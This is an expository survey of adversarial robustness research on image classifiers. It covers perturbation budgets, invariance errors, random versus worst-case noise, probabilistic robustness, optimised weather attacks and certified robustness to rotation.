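MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and a budget of 0.4 is almost thirteen times the 8/255 that is common for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same conflict nevertheless exists for photographs, but stays hidden because nobody can yet train networks that withstand large changes to them. In one of their examples, a pineapple replaces the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. In a second example, a strawberry replaces a hermit crab, a change of size 22. They argue that the same must happen in any collection with small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small change.

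One such pair proves that ℓ2 distance and human labels are misaligned. It doesn't show that existing tests allow such changes, because a common ℓ2 training budget for ImageNet is 3.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, offer evidence that the usual budgets are too small to change an image's class. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest training images of different classes and found 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, where the usual budget is about 0.031. If classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is correct for every change of up to r, so they conclude that robustness and accuracy are compatible.

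People relabelled a fifth of the digits that the program altered at a budget of 0.3, even though that budget is below half of 0.737 (about 0.37) and therefore safe by this measure. The measurement compares only images already in the collection, which did not include the altered digits. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured actual datasets, not all the images that could occur.

The narrowness of the data also explains how a network can become too robust without losing accuracy on ordinary digits. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to predict whether a digit is an 8, though it has little to do with being an 8, and changes of 0.4 don't disturb this clue. Tramèr and colleagues give a mathematical example in which each input consists of two numbers. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign determines the true class. The second is +1 or −1 and, in the tidied training data, almost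 always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is nearly always right and withstands every change of up to 0.99. But changing the first number by slightly more than ½ can reverse the true class, and the classifier's answer stays the same.

Data augmentation could break such links, in this example by randomising the second number. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues added rotated and shifted digits to the training data. The networks then agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained against large ℓ∞ changes still did worse than a network not trained against such changes.

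Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, instead trained a network on adversarial perturbations and class-changing digits together, using human labels for the latter. They tested it on digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand:

| Training | Accuracy on adversarial perturbations (0.3) | Agreement with people on class-changing digits |
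|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80% |
| Adversarial perturbations only | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds | 79% | 71% |

Training on both kinds gives a better balance but not the best result in either column. It also needs people to label the altered digits. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network with labels from the program instead, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9 percent.

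*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) proposes a rule for large perturbations of photographs. The classifier should change its answer when, and only when, people change theirs, and the rule doesn't cover images that people can't label. Because labelling every altered training image is impractical, the method's goal on CIFAR-10 is weaker. It is robustness to all changes within 8/255 and, for larger changes up to 16/255, only to those that preserve the human label.

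### The budgets used on photographs

Invariance errors occur on photographs if the change can be of any size. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, gradually changed a photograph of a goose into one of a Scottish terrier, avoiding directions that would lower the network's confidence in "goose". The final picture looked like the terrier, but the network still labelled it a goose with high confidence. The method worked on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The result is weak evidence about budgets, because the final picture is almost indistinguishable from the terrier photograph, and the same failure is a sensitivity error if that photograph is treated as the original.

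In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used neural networks to alter photographs by up to 30 in ℓ2 distance, then asked people to sort the results into nine groups of animals. People's answers barely changed when the alterations came from an ordinary network. When they came from a network trained to withstand perturbations of 3, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original class. The same distance limit therefore allows both changes that people ignore and changes that alter what they see, although 30 is ten times the perturbation size used in training.

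*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* contains the most detailed human test at a standard budget. Its record-setting network failed on 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images under attack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The researchers called an image valid if two of the four raters, or one confident person, chose the original class. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, and in 39 percent of those the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Because the network and the people changed their answers together, these cases are neither sensitivity nor invariance errors, but the benchmark counts them as failures. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 percent.

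Three raters from one team are a small sample. The published averages also imply that the raters misread more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the attack did not create all of the confusion. The study can't show how common invariance errors are at 8/255, because it collected human labels only for images on which the network failed. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports anecdotally that a lecture audience, given a short list of classes, mostly labelled an altered house as a road and an altered sea as a mountain, with both changes within 8/255.

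The same budget can be mild on other images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that attacks at 8/255 changed its images about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing did, according to a learned measure of visual difference. Researchers still set budgets largely by convention. *SORA* (2026), a method for faster adversarial training, uses 8/255 because earlier work did, but lowers it to 3/255 for greyscale tissue images to avoid changing their true class.

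Robustness at a standard budget also doesn't give a network human class boundaries. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each of the four classifiers, all trained at 4/255, matched people about half the time, largely because people had to side with one classifier in each pair, which fixed the average at 50 percent. Results from 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the images, are better evidence. These classifiers matched a person's choice 67.3 percent of the time, while people matched one another 81.3 percent of the time. Reznik and colleagues generated the images from scratch, so the gap doesn't measure how many photographs can change class within 4/255. *A New Kind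 of Adversarial Example* (2026) still lists as an open question whether robustness to small changes protects a network against large changes that leave its answer the same.

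## Random noise and worst-case noise of the same size

A perturbation budget limits the size of a change, but the harm a change does depends far more on its direction. A network can classify a 224 by 224 colour photograph (a common input size for ImageNet classifiers) correctly under 99 percent of random noise vectors of a certain length, yet misclassify it after a change more than a hundred times shorter. Lengths in this section are ℓ2 distances unless stated otherwise.

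### Direction and the number of pixels

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared the sizes of adversarial and random changes that alter a classifier's answer. The adversarial length is the length of the shortest change that alters the answer. The random length is the greatest length at which a change in a random direction has at most a small stated probability of altering it. They proved that, for linear classifiers, the random length exceeds the adversarial length by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the number of values in the image.

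"Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations" shows how small an adversarial change can be, using pictures that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class, so a linear classifier can ignore the line, add up the brightness and be right every time. If the pictures have 100 by 100 pixels and a is 0.001, darkening every pixel by 0.001 brings a vertical picture to the boundary between the classes. This change has a length of only 0.1. Random noise is spread over 10,000 independent directions, and only the direction that changes total brightness affects the classifier. About a hundredth of the noise's length falls in that direction, so the noise needs a length of about 10 to have a similar effect.

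In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied noise between random and worst-case, which they call semi-random. They pick m random directions in the n-dimensional input space, then search for the shortest harmful change that combines only those directions. The noise ranges from random at m = 1 to worst-case at m = n. For a flat boundary, the best direction is perpendicular to it. The m random directions capture on average m/n of that direction's squared length, so the change must be about √(n/m) times as long as the worst-case one.

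A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing a classifier's output along a single random direction takes a change roughly 388 times as long as the shortest one that works. If the search can use ten random directions, the factor is about 123, and if it can use 1 percent of the directions, the factor is 10. A change ten times the shortest may still be invisible, so restricting an attacker to a small random part of the space of images gives little protection.

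The formula fits real networks closely. On four networks, two of them for ImageNet, Fawzi and colleagues measured the shortest harmful change for 1,000 images each, with m between 1 percent and 100 percent of n. The average distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted distance. They also used a search to combine faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at different positions and sizes. The result looked the same as the original photograph, but the network labelled it a pineapple. The theorem does not cover this example because the directions were not random. The example still shows that a search can succeed with highly structured changes.

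### From an error rate in noise to a distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry to predict how close the nearest error should be. Take a correctly classified image at distance r from a flat boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Movement parallel to the boundary cannot change the answer. The movement towards it follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t, the error rate μ and the distance r satisfy

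$$\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma), \qquad r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

An error rate of 1 percent puts the boundary 2.33σ from the image. The squares of the noise vector's n entries average σ², so its length is close to σ√n, which is 388σ for the 224 by 224 image. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

The gap between the length of typical noise and the distance to the boundary disappears when there are few dimensions. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, the boundary is 0.23 away. Typical noise has a length of about 0.17 in three dimensions, which is too short to reach the boundary, and 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

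To test the formula on networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each image reached 1 percent error, then used a gradient attack to find a nearby error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to what the formula predicts for a flat boundary. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one photograph of a panda, the network classified it as a "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could target any wrong class found an error much closer, at 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error in noise does not predict the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

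By the same formula, a classifier with a flat boundary resists all perturbations up to an ℓ2 size of 0.5, the usual limit for CIFAR images, only if it misclassifies no more than about 3 in 10 million noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of that strength and tested it on the same noise, about 40 percent of test images still had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000.

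### What survives when the boundary curves

If the decision boundary can have any shape, the error rate in noise around a clean image does not determine the distance from that image to the nearest error. Suppose a classifier were right everywhere within a distance of σ√n of the image and wrong everywhere beyond it. About half of all noisy copies would be errors, but none would be close to the image. Conversely, an attacker could reach a tiny pocket of errors right beside the image, but random noise would almost never land in it.

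A weaker result holds for every boundary, but it concerns the noisy copies instead of the clean image. Ford and colleagues derive it from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how probability spreads around a set. If noise causes an error rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At 1 percent error, at least half are within 2.33σ of an error. A flat boundary keeps the noisy copies as far from errors as the error rate allows.

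Fawzi and colleagues' 2016 theorem covers clean images if the boundary is flat enough. They measure flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. For a search over 1 percent of the directions, the ball's radius must be about 500 times the distance from the image to the boundary. For a single random direction in a 224 by 224 image, it must be more than 750,000 times that distance. They could not measure the radius in so many dimensions, so they inspected two-dimensional slices, where the boundaries looked nearly flat except where two of them met. Estimates from these slices satisfied the condition for searches over 0.1 percent of the directions. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the √n rule could still hold where the condition fails.

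Handwritten digits are an exception to the link between the two kinds of error. Ford and colleagues tested an MNIST network that was adversarially trained, meaning that each training step searched for perturbations and trained the network on them. It withstood small ℓ∞ changes but did worse than an ordinary network in random noise. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2 percent, against 96.9 percent for the ordinary network. With noise that blackened random pixels, its accuracy was 27.5 percent, against 81.4 percent. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones, so its decision boundary is far from flat.

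### Training for one kind of robustness

On photographs, the geometry suggests that pushing the boundary away from the images should help against both random and worst-case noise. Ford and colleagues confirmed this for CIFAR-10. Training with Gaussian noise improved accuracy under attack, though less than adversarial training did, and adversarial training improved accuracy in noise. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severity levels except where a single level is listed.

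| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on Gaussian noise (σ up to 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Fog, level 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 38.0 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Contrast, level 5 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

In the densest fog, adversarial training cut accuracy by more than 32 points, a serious loss that the average obscures and that would matter a great deal for a car camera. Fog and low contrast both shrink the differences between pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences may also ignore what remains of the picture. Ford and colleagues did not test this explanation.

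They suggest noise as an easy check on claimed defences. Several published defences had only made gradients useless to the attack, so it missed errors that still existed. None of those they examined improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so testing in noise would have given a warning before anyone designed a stronger attack. But the MNIST network would fail this check despite its real robustness to small ℓ∞ changes, so failing it is reason to suspect a defence but doesn't prove that the defence is ineffective.

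They also found a problem with the published ImageNet-C files, which store the corrupted images as JPEGs. An ImageNet network trained on noise was 57 percent accurate on the strongest Gaussian noise when the researchers added it in memory, but only 10 percent accurate on the published files, although people can hardly see the difference. Compression artefacts can therefore account for much of a network's apparent weakness to noise.

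How much adversarial training helps with corruptions depends on the perturbation budget. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found that an ordinary ResNet-18 was 74.6 percent accurate on CIFAR-10-C. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7 percent, although accuracy on fog and contrast fell. The standard budget of 8/255 lowered overall accuracy to 73.8 percent because it reduced accuracy on clean images too much. Earlier studies had mostly tested networks trained for maximum adversarial robustness and concluded that such training did not help with corruptions. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even a tuned budget raised accuracy only from 47.5 to 48.4 percent.

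Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained only on images with Gaussian noise of one strength had a higher loss at both stronger and weaker noise. Leaving half of the training images clean largely fixed this and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5 to 85.0 percent. That score overstates the method's general benefit because the benchmark itself contains Gaussian noise. Siedel and colleagues measured error both on all corruptions and on the non-noise corruptions alone. On CIFAR-100, training on a single strong type of random ℓ2 noise cut the average error over all corruptions from 51.3 to 46.3 percent but left the error on non-noise corruptions at about 46 percent. A mixture of three types of noise at various strengths lowered the non-noise error to 41.8 percent but raised clean error from 23.2 to 26.0 percent.

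Another way to broaden adversarial training is to change how it measures the distance between images. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) measured how differently two images activate the layers of a neural network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. During training, they searched for the most harmful image within a set distance of the original, measured this way. They then tested the network on ImageNet-100 with five attacks not used in its training, including recolouring and small spatial distortions. The network classified 32.5 percent of images correctly under all five attacks, compared with 12.3 percent for ℓ2 training and 0.5 percent for ℓ∞ training.

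This broader robustness to attacks did not extend to corruptions on the same classes. Kireev and colleagues tested a released network of this type on corrupted ImageNet-100 images, and its accuracy was 45.2 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for their ordinary network. On clean images, the accuracies were 71.5 and 86.6 percent. Their faster variant perturbs the network's internal layers directly and uses small perturbation budgets tuned for corruptions. It reached 48.8 percent on the corrupted ImageNet-100 images and 84.1 percent on CIFAR-10-C, and combining it with the best augmentation methods raised their accuracy by one to two points. Worst-case training can thus improve average accuracy under corruption, but the best settings for this differ from the best settings for resisting attacks.

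### Tolerating a small share of failures

Probabilistic robustness makes the degree of strictness an explicit setting. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a distribution Q over the allowed changes and a tolerance ρ. An image passes if the classifier errs on at most a fraction ρ of the changes, and the score is the share of images that pass:

$$A_{\text{prob}}(\rho) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(P_{\delta\sim Q}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)\le \rho\Big)$$

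In average-case accuracy, an image that fails half the time can go unnoticed among others that never fail. Here such an image counts as a failure for any ρ below one half. Setting ρ to 0 comes close to the worst-case requirement, but it still does not count errors so isolated that random draws have zero probability of hitting them.

An earlier proposal, *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case* by Rice, Bair, Zhang and Kolter (2021), interpolates between the average and the worst case by raising each loss to a power q, averaging, and taking the q-th root. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when the network is confidently wrong. If a classifier has a loss of 1 on one in ten changes to an input and 0 on the rest, the result is 0.1 for q = 1, 0.32 for q = 2 and 0.79 for q = 10, and it approaches the maximum of 1 as q grows. Robey and colleagues object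 that this quantity is hard to compute during training and that q, unlike ρ, does not correspond to a stated level of robustness.

Training for a given ρ needs a substitute for the pass mark, because a count of failures jumps from one value to another and gives no gradient to follow. Robey and colleagues borrow a measure from finance, conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of cases. If L(δ) is the loss after a change δ, it equals

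$$\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha + \tfrac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[\max(0,\,L(\delta)-\alpha)\big]\Big\}$$

For each training image, the method draws random changes, adjusts the threshold α until about a fraction ρ of the losses exceed it, and then updates the network to reduce the excess. With 20 draws and ρ = 0.1, it trains on roughly the two draws with the highest losses. With ρ = 1, it averages over all draws, which is ordinary training on noisy images. The method doesn't search for adversarial changes, so it takes considerably less computation than adversarial training.

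On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues drew random changes uniformly from within the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They compared their method with others, including DALE, which had the best accuracy under attack of the adversarial training methods they tested. The figures are percentages of test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Passing at ρ = 0.1 | Passing at ρ = 0.01 | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
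| Ordinary | 94.38 | 86.35 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Rice and colleagues' method | 85.07 | 79.50 | 74.76 | 3.24 |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83 | 83.77 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 91.45 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The probabilistically trained network is the best at both tolerances and nearly as accurate on clean images as the ordinary network, but it fails on almost every image under attack. The flat-boundary model shows why these results are compatible. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of equal size and random noise fills the 8/255 budget. The classifier then meets the 1 percent tolerance as soon as it withstands worst-case changes of 2.4 percent of that budget, or about 0.19/255, which is less than a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

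This also explains why the approach is appealing in theory. For a linear classifier and two classes of Gaussian data, Robey and colleagues prove that the accuracy lost by requiring robustness at any fixed positive ρ shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, while the accuracy lost by requiring full worst-case robustness does not. The first loss shrinks because, in high dimensions, the requirement demands very little protection against a search for harmful perturbations.

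### Benchmarks and limits on learning

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison of 229 models across seven datasets and ten network designs. They conclude that adversarial training usually improves accuracy under random changes too, in most cases by more than methods designed for that purpose. The specialised methods do little against attacks, but they give higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance.

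The CIFAR-10 results above suggest the opposite for random changes, but the ranking depends on whether clean accuracy counts. Between clean images and the 1 percent tolerance, DALE's score falls by 1.9 points and the probabilistic method's by 5.3. Zhang and colleagues also define probabilistic robustness differently, as the probability that an image is still classified correctly after a random change, without a pass mark, so its average over images is average-case accuracy.

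Every such score also depends on the distribution Q, which a tester rarely knows for a camera in use. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator for use when Q is unknown.

Training for a tolerance has theoretical limits. Robey and colleagues showed that, for some families of classifiers, probabilistic robustness needs no more training examples than ordinary accuracy does, while worst-case robustness needs many more. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, proved that this advantage does not hold for every family. For every ρ below 1, they constructed a very simple family that is learnable in the ordinary sense, but not for probabilistic robustness if the training method must choose a member of the family. However large the training set, such a method can, with probability at least 1/7,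 choose a classifier that fails the tolerance on more than an eighth of cases, even though another member of the family never fails it.

The construction depends on the sharp pass mark. Around certain points, every classifier in the family already errs on exactly a fraction ρ of the changes, which is the limit, so a tiny number of additional errors makes some classifiers fail at some of these points. These failures occur in so many combinations that a learner cannot tell from the training examples which classifier to choose.

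Raman and colleagues show that learning succeeds with a small margin, meaning that the learned classifier must meet a tolerance of ρ but only has to do as well as the best classifier at a stricter tolerance ρ*. The sufficient number of examples grows roughly as 1/(ρ − ρ*)², so reducing the margin from 2 percentage points to 1 roughly quadruples it. Learning also succeeds if the penalty rises gradually with the failure rate instead of jumping at ρ. The impossibility result concerns a specially built family and does not show that neural networks fail in this way, but it is a reason to train for a stricter tolerance than the application needs.

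### What 299 random tests can establish

For a fixed classifier and a single image, a tester can check a tolerance by counting failures in independent draws of the noise. If the failure rate were 1 percent or more, the chance of seeing no failure in k draws would be at most 0.99ᵏ, which first falls below 5 percent at k = 299. A tester who sees no failure in 299 draws can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent. At the same confidence, a tolerance of ρ requires about 3/ρ draws without a failure, or 3 million for a tolerance of one in a million.

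Smaller samples give weak evidence about any single image. Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image to measure average accuracy. If a tester used 100 draws to check whether an image met the 1 percent tolerance, and allowed one failure, an image with a true failure rate of 2 percent would pass about 40 percent of the time.

The 95 percent statement holds only for changes drawn from Q, and an attacker searches for errors instead of drawing from Q. Even an enormous number of successful draws would give little assurance against such a search. If the boundary is flat, cutting the failure rate in Gaussian noise from 1 percent to one in a million makes errors ten thousand times rarer but only about doubles the distance to the nearest one, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. On a 224 by 224 colour image, 4.75σ is about 1/82 of the length of typical noise.

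## Fog, snow and rotation chosen to make a model fail

Changes that look natural also lower accuracy much more when a search chooses them than when they are random. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies 74.8 percent of a sample of ImageNet photographs with randomly generated snow, almost as many as without snow. When a search chooses the snow to make the model fail, the model's accuracy on ImageNet is 0.1 percent.

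Both figures come from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which has two very different versions. Kang and colleagues wrote the original in 2019. Maximilian Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues published an expanded version in 2023, with mostly new attacks, a new score and a study of human raters.

### Weather as a set of variables

Programs that draw artificial weather start from random numbers. A common method for fog, the diamond-square algorithm, sets the brightness at the corners of a grid, then repeatedly fills in the points between them, giving each the average brightness of its neighbours plus a random offset. The fog attack adjusts these random numbers to make the classifier fail.

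Let A(x, δ) be the image that results from applying the effect to photograph x with variables δ. The allowed images are

$$S_x = \{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The attack, called projected gradient descent, starts with random values for the variables and moves them in the direction that increases the classifier's error, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with pixels. If the change exceeds ε, the attack moves the variables back to the nearest permitted values. It then repeats the process. The 2023 version takes 80 steps for fog and 100 for snow, where the variables are the intensities of individual snowflakes.

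In the 2019 examples, the snowflakes became fainter as the search went on, and light snow chosen this way exposed errors better than heavy random snow did.

### Setting the strength

The budget ε limits the attack's variables rather than the pixel changes. In the 2023 version, the medium setting is 0.5 in ℓ∞ for fog and 15 in ℓ2 for snow, but you can't tell from either number how much of the picture remains visible. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes a fog attack on classifiers of remote-sensing images that also has no pixel budget. It sets the attack's strength by how much of the fog layer it blends into the image, and uses 0.6 as a compromise between visibility and attack strength.

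In 2019, Kang and colleagues calibrated each attack against networks trained to resist it, using ImageNet-100. The smallest size was the largest ε at which such a network still came within 3 points of the 87 percent that an ordinary network scores on clean images. The largest was the ε at which the trained network's accuracy fell below 25 percent or the images began to confuse people. Between these limits they chose six sizes at which the attack was about as hard to resist as the ℓ∞ attack. The score for attack A, called unforeseen adversarial robustness (UAR), is then

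$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the tested model's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy achieved by training against the same attack. A score of 100 means the model does as well as the best one trained against this attack, although it may still make many errors.

The calibration worked poorly for fog. At the largest size, a network trained against fog was still 64.7 percent accurate, compared with 12.9 percent for the ℓ∞ attack. By the paper's rule, human confusion must therefore have set the limit on fog, but the 2019 version does not report how well people recognised the images.

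The 2023 version reports how accurately people classify images altered by eight core attacks at medium strength: snow, JPEG, elastic warping, pixelation and four artificial patterns. Four raters labelled each image by choosing from a list of classes or marking it as too corrupted. The majority answer was right for 95.4 percent of clean images, 90.0 percent of images with optimised snow and about 91 percent of images across all eight attacks. Accuracy was lowest, at 80.2 percent, for "glitch", which greys the picture and shifts its colours in horizontal bands.

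These results make it unlikely that the attacks succeed mainly by hiding the object. The raters' scores can't be compared directly with a network's, because the example screen offers raters four classes, while the network has to choose among 1,000. The instructions also told raters that one of the labels was correct and asked them to avoid the "too corrupted" option unless necessary. The raters did not see fog, which is one of eleven attacks outside the core set.

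### Random and optimised versions compared

The 2023 score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy under the eight core attacks at medium strength. Kang and colleagues also measured accuracy with the variables left at their random starting values, which allows a comparison between random and optimised versions of the same effects. The table also lists each network's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

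| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C error | Accuracy, random effects | Accuracy, optimised effects (UA2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 5 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

The two adversarially trained networks have the lowest accuracy under random effects and the highest under optimised ones. They score low under random effects because they are less accurate on clean images, at 54.5 and 56.1 percent compared with 76.1 percent for the ordinary network. Random effects reduce their accuracy by 13 to 14 points and the ordinary network's by 21.

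Snow accounts for little of the accuracy lost to the random distortions. Random coloured polygons alone reduce an ordinary ResNet-50 to 6.3 percent accuracy, so that distortion hardly needs to be optimised to make the model fail. The random and optimised versions also have the same limit on their variables but may not be equally strong, so optimisation may not explain the whole difference in accuracy between them.

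In another experiment, trying 1,000 random settings for each image left accuracy at 74.1 percent, while following the gradients cut it to 7.2 percent. So for at least two thirds of the images, the classifier was right under every random setting tried but wrong under a setting found by following the gradients. If the random settings were drawn independently, a classifier that is right under all 1,000 for an image very probably fails on fewer than 0.3 percent of random settings for that image.

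Many of these errors are specific to one network. Snow optimised against a ResNet-50 reduced that network's accuracy to 3.1 percent, but a small vision transformer, which has a different design, scored 55.5 percent on the same images. The transformer scored 78.6 percent with random snow, so the two networks share some of the weakness.

In the 2019 version, networks trained against stronger optimised JPEG changes resisted those changes better but did worse on ordinary JPEG compression than networks trained against weaker ones. They still did better on ordinary compression than networks with no such training. Kang and colleagues suggest that the loss of clean accuracy is again the cause.

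Both versions conclude that resistance to small pixel changes does not reliably predict resistance to other attacks. In the 2019 version, raising the limit on ℓ∞ changes in training from 4/255 to 32/255 increased a network's UAR against ℓ∞ attacks from 72.1 to 88.1, but reduced its average UAR over six other attacks, including fog and snow, from 42.3 to 31.8. Training against ℓ2 changes gave the best average, 50.7, compared with 14.0 for ordinary training.

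The best model in 2023 was DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained mostly on unlabelled images. Its UA2 was 27.7 percent without any adversarial training. That figure may be too high, because the weather attacks use the same basic search as the benchmark's own ℓ∞ attack, which missed some of the model's failures. DINOv2 was 15.3 percent accurate under that ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

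### Proving that no angle in a range causes an error

Some natural changes have so few variables that a proof can replace a search for failures. Rotation has only one, the angle. A classifier that is right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees could still fail in between, so testing many angles does not prove that it is right at all of them. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) presents Semantify-NN, a method that can verify a classifier over every angle in a range.

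Verifiers like the one used on handwritten digits start from a range of values for each pixel. Rotating an image by a few degrees can change a pixel from black to white. If every pixel may vary that much independently, the allowed set includes many images that no rotation could produce, and the proof fails.

Semantify-NN puts an extra layer in front of the network. The layer's input is the angle and its output is the rotated photograph, so the combined network has a single input, and the verifier only has to cover a range of that one number. The same idea works for hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel. If h is the hue on a scale from 0 to 6 and σᵢ(h) is the larger of 0 and h − i, the amount of red in a fully saturated colour is

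$$\phi_R(h) = 1 - \sigma_1(h) + \sigma_2(h) + \sigma_4(h) - \sigma_5(h)$$

Red stays at full strength until h = 1, falls to zero by h = 2, and rises again between 4 and 5. Many neural networks use the same σ functions, so a verifier can handle the hue layer like any other.

Rotation is harder to certify because each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby original pixels, and the weights rise and fall sharply as the angle changes. The verifier approximates the weights with straight-line bounds, which are loose over a wide range of angles. For a small network that recognises German traffic signs, a single pass certified only 0.041 degrees on average. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore divided the range into half-degree intervals and certified each one separately, splitting it into 100 parts to tighten the bounds. This raised the average certified rotation to 31.53 degrees. Testing a grid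 of angles found errors at 33.43 degrees on average, so a better method could certify only slightly larger rotations on average.

Splitting is necessary even for a perfect classifier. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if one pass certifies a set of images, it also certifies every blend of them. They show two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. Certifying both copies as a 3 in one pass would also certify their average as a 3, which is impossible if the network correctly classifies that average as an 8.

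The certificate applies to one photograph at a time, and 31.53 degrees is an average, so some signs have smaller certified ranges. It covers rotation of the digital image with one way of averaging pixels and filling in the corners, but not a tilted sign in fog. The experiments also tested each image against only one randomly chosen wrong class, so the range in which no other class wins could be smaller. On a CIFAR-10 network, the proof reached 10.65 degrees and the grid found errors only at 30.81, so it is unknown whether the network makes errors between those angles.

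### What the worst case means without an attacker

An engineer who expects no attacker still has to decide whether a failure found by search could happen on the road, and that depends heavily on how many variables are involved. Tilt is a single variable, so if a classifier fails at 12 degrees and the camera mount can slip that far, the failure will eventually occur. Optimised fog depends on many variables that must all take harmful values together, and 1,000 random tries usually miss such failures. The search also isn't limited to shapes that real fog could take. A failure in optimised fog therefore doesn't show that ordinary fog is dangerous for the classifier.

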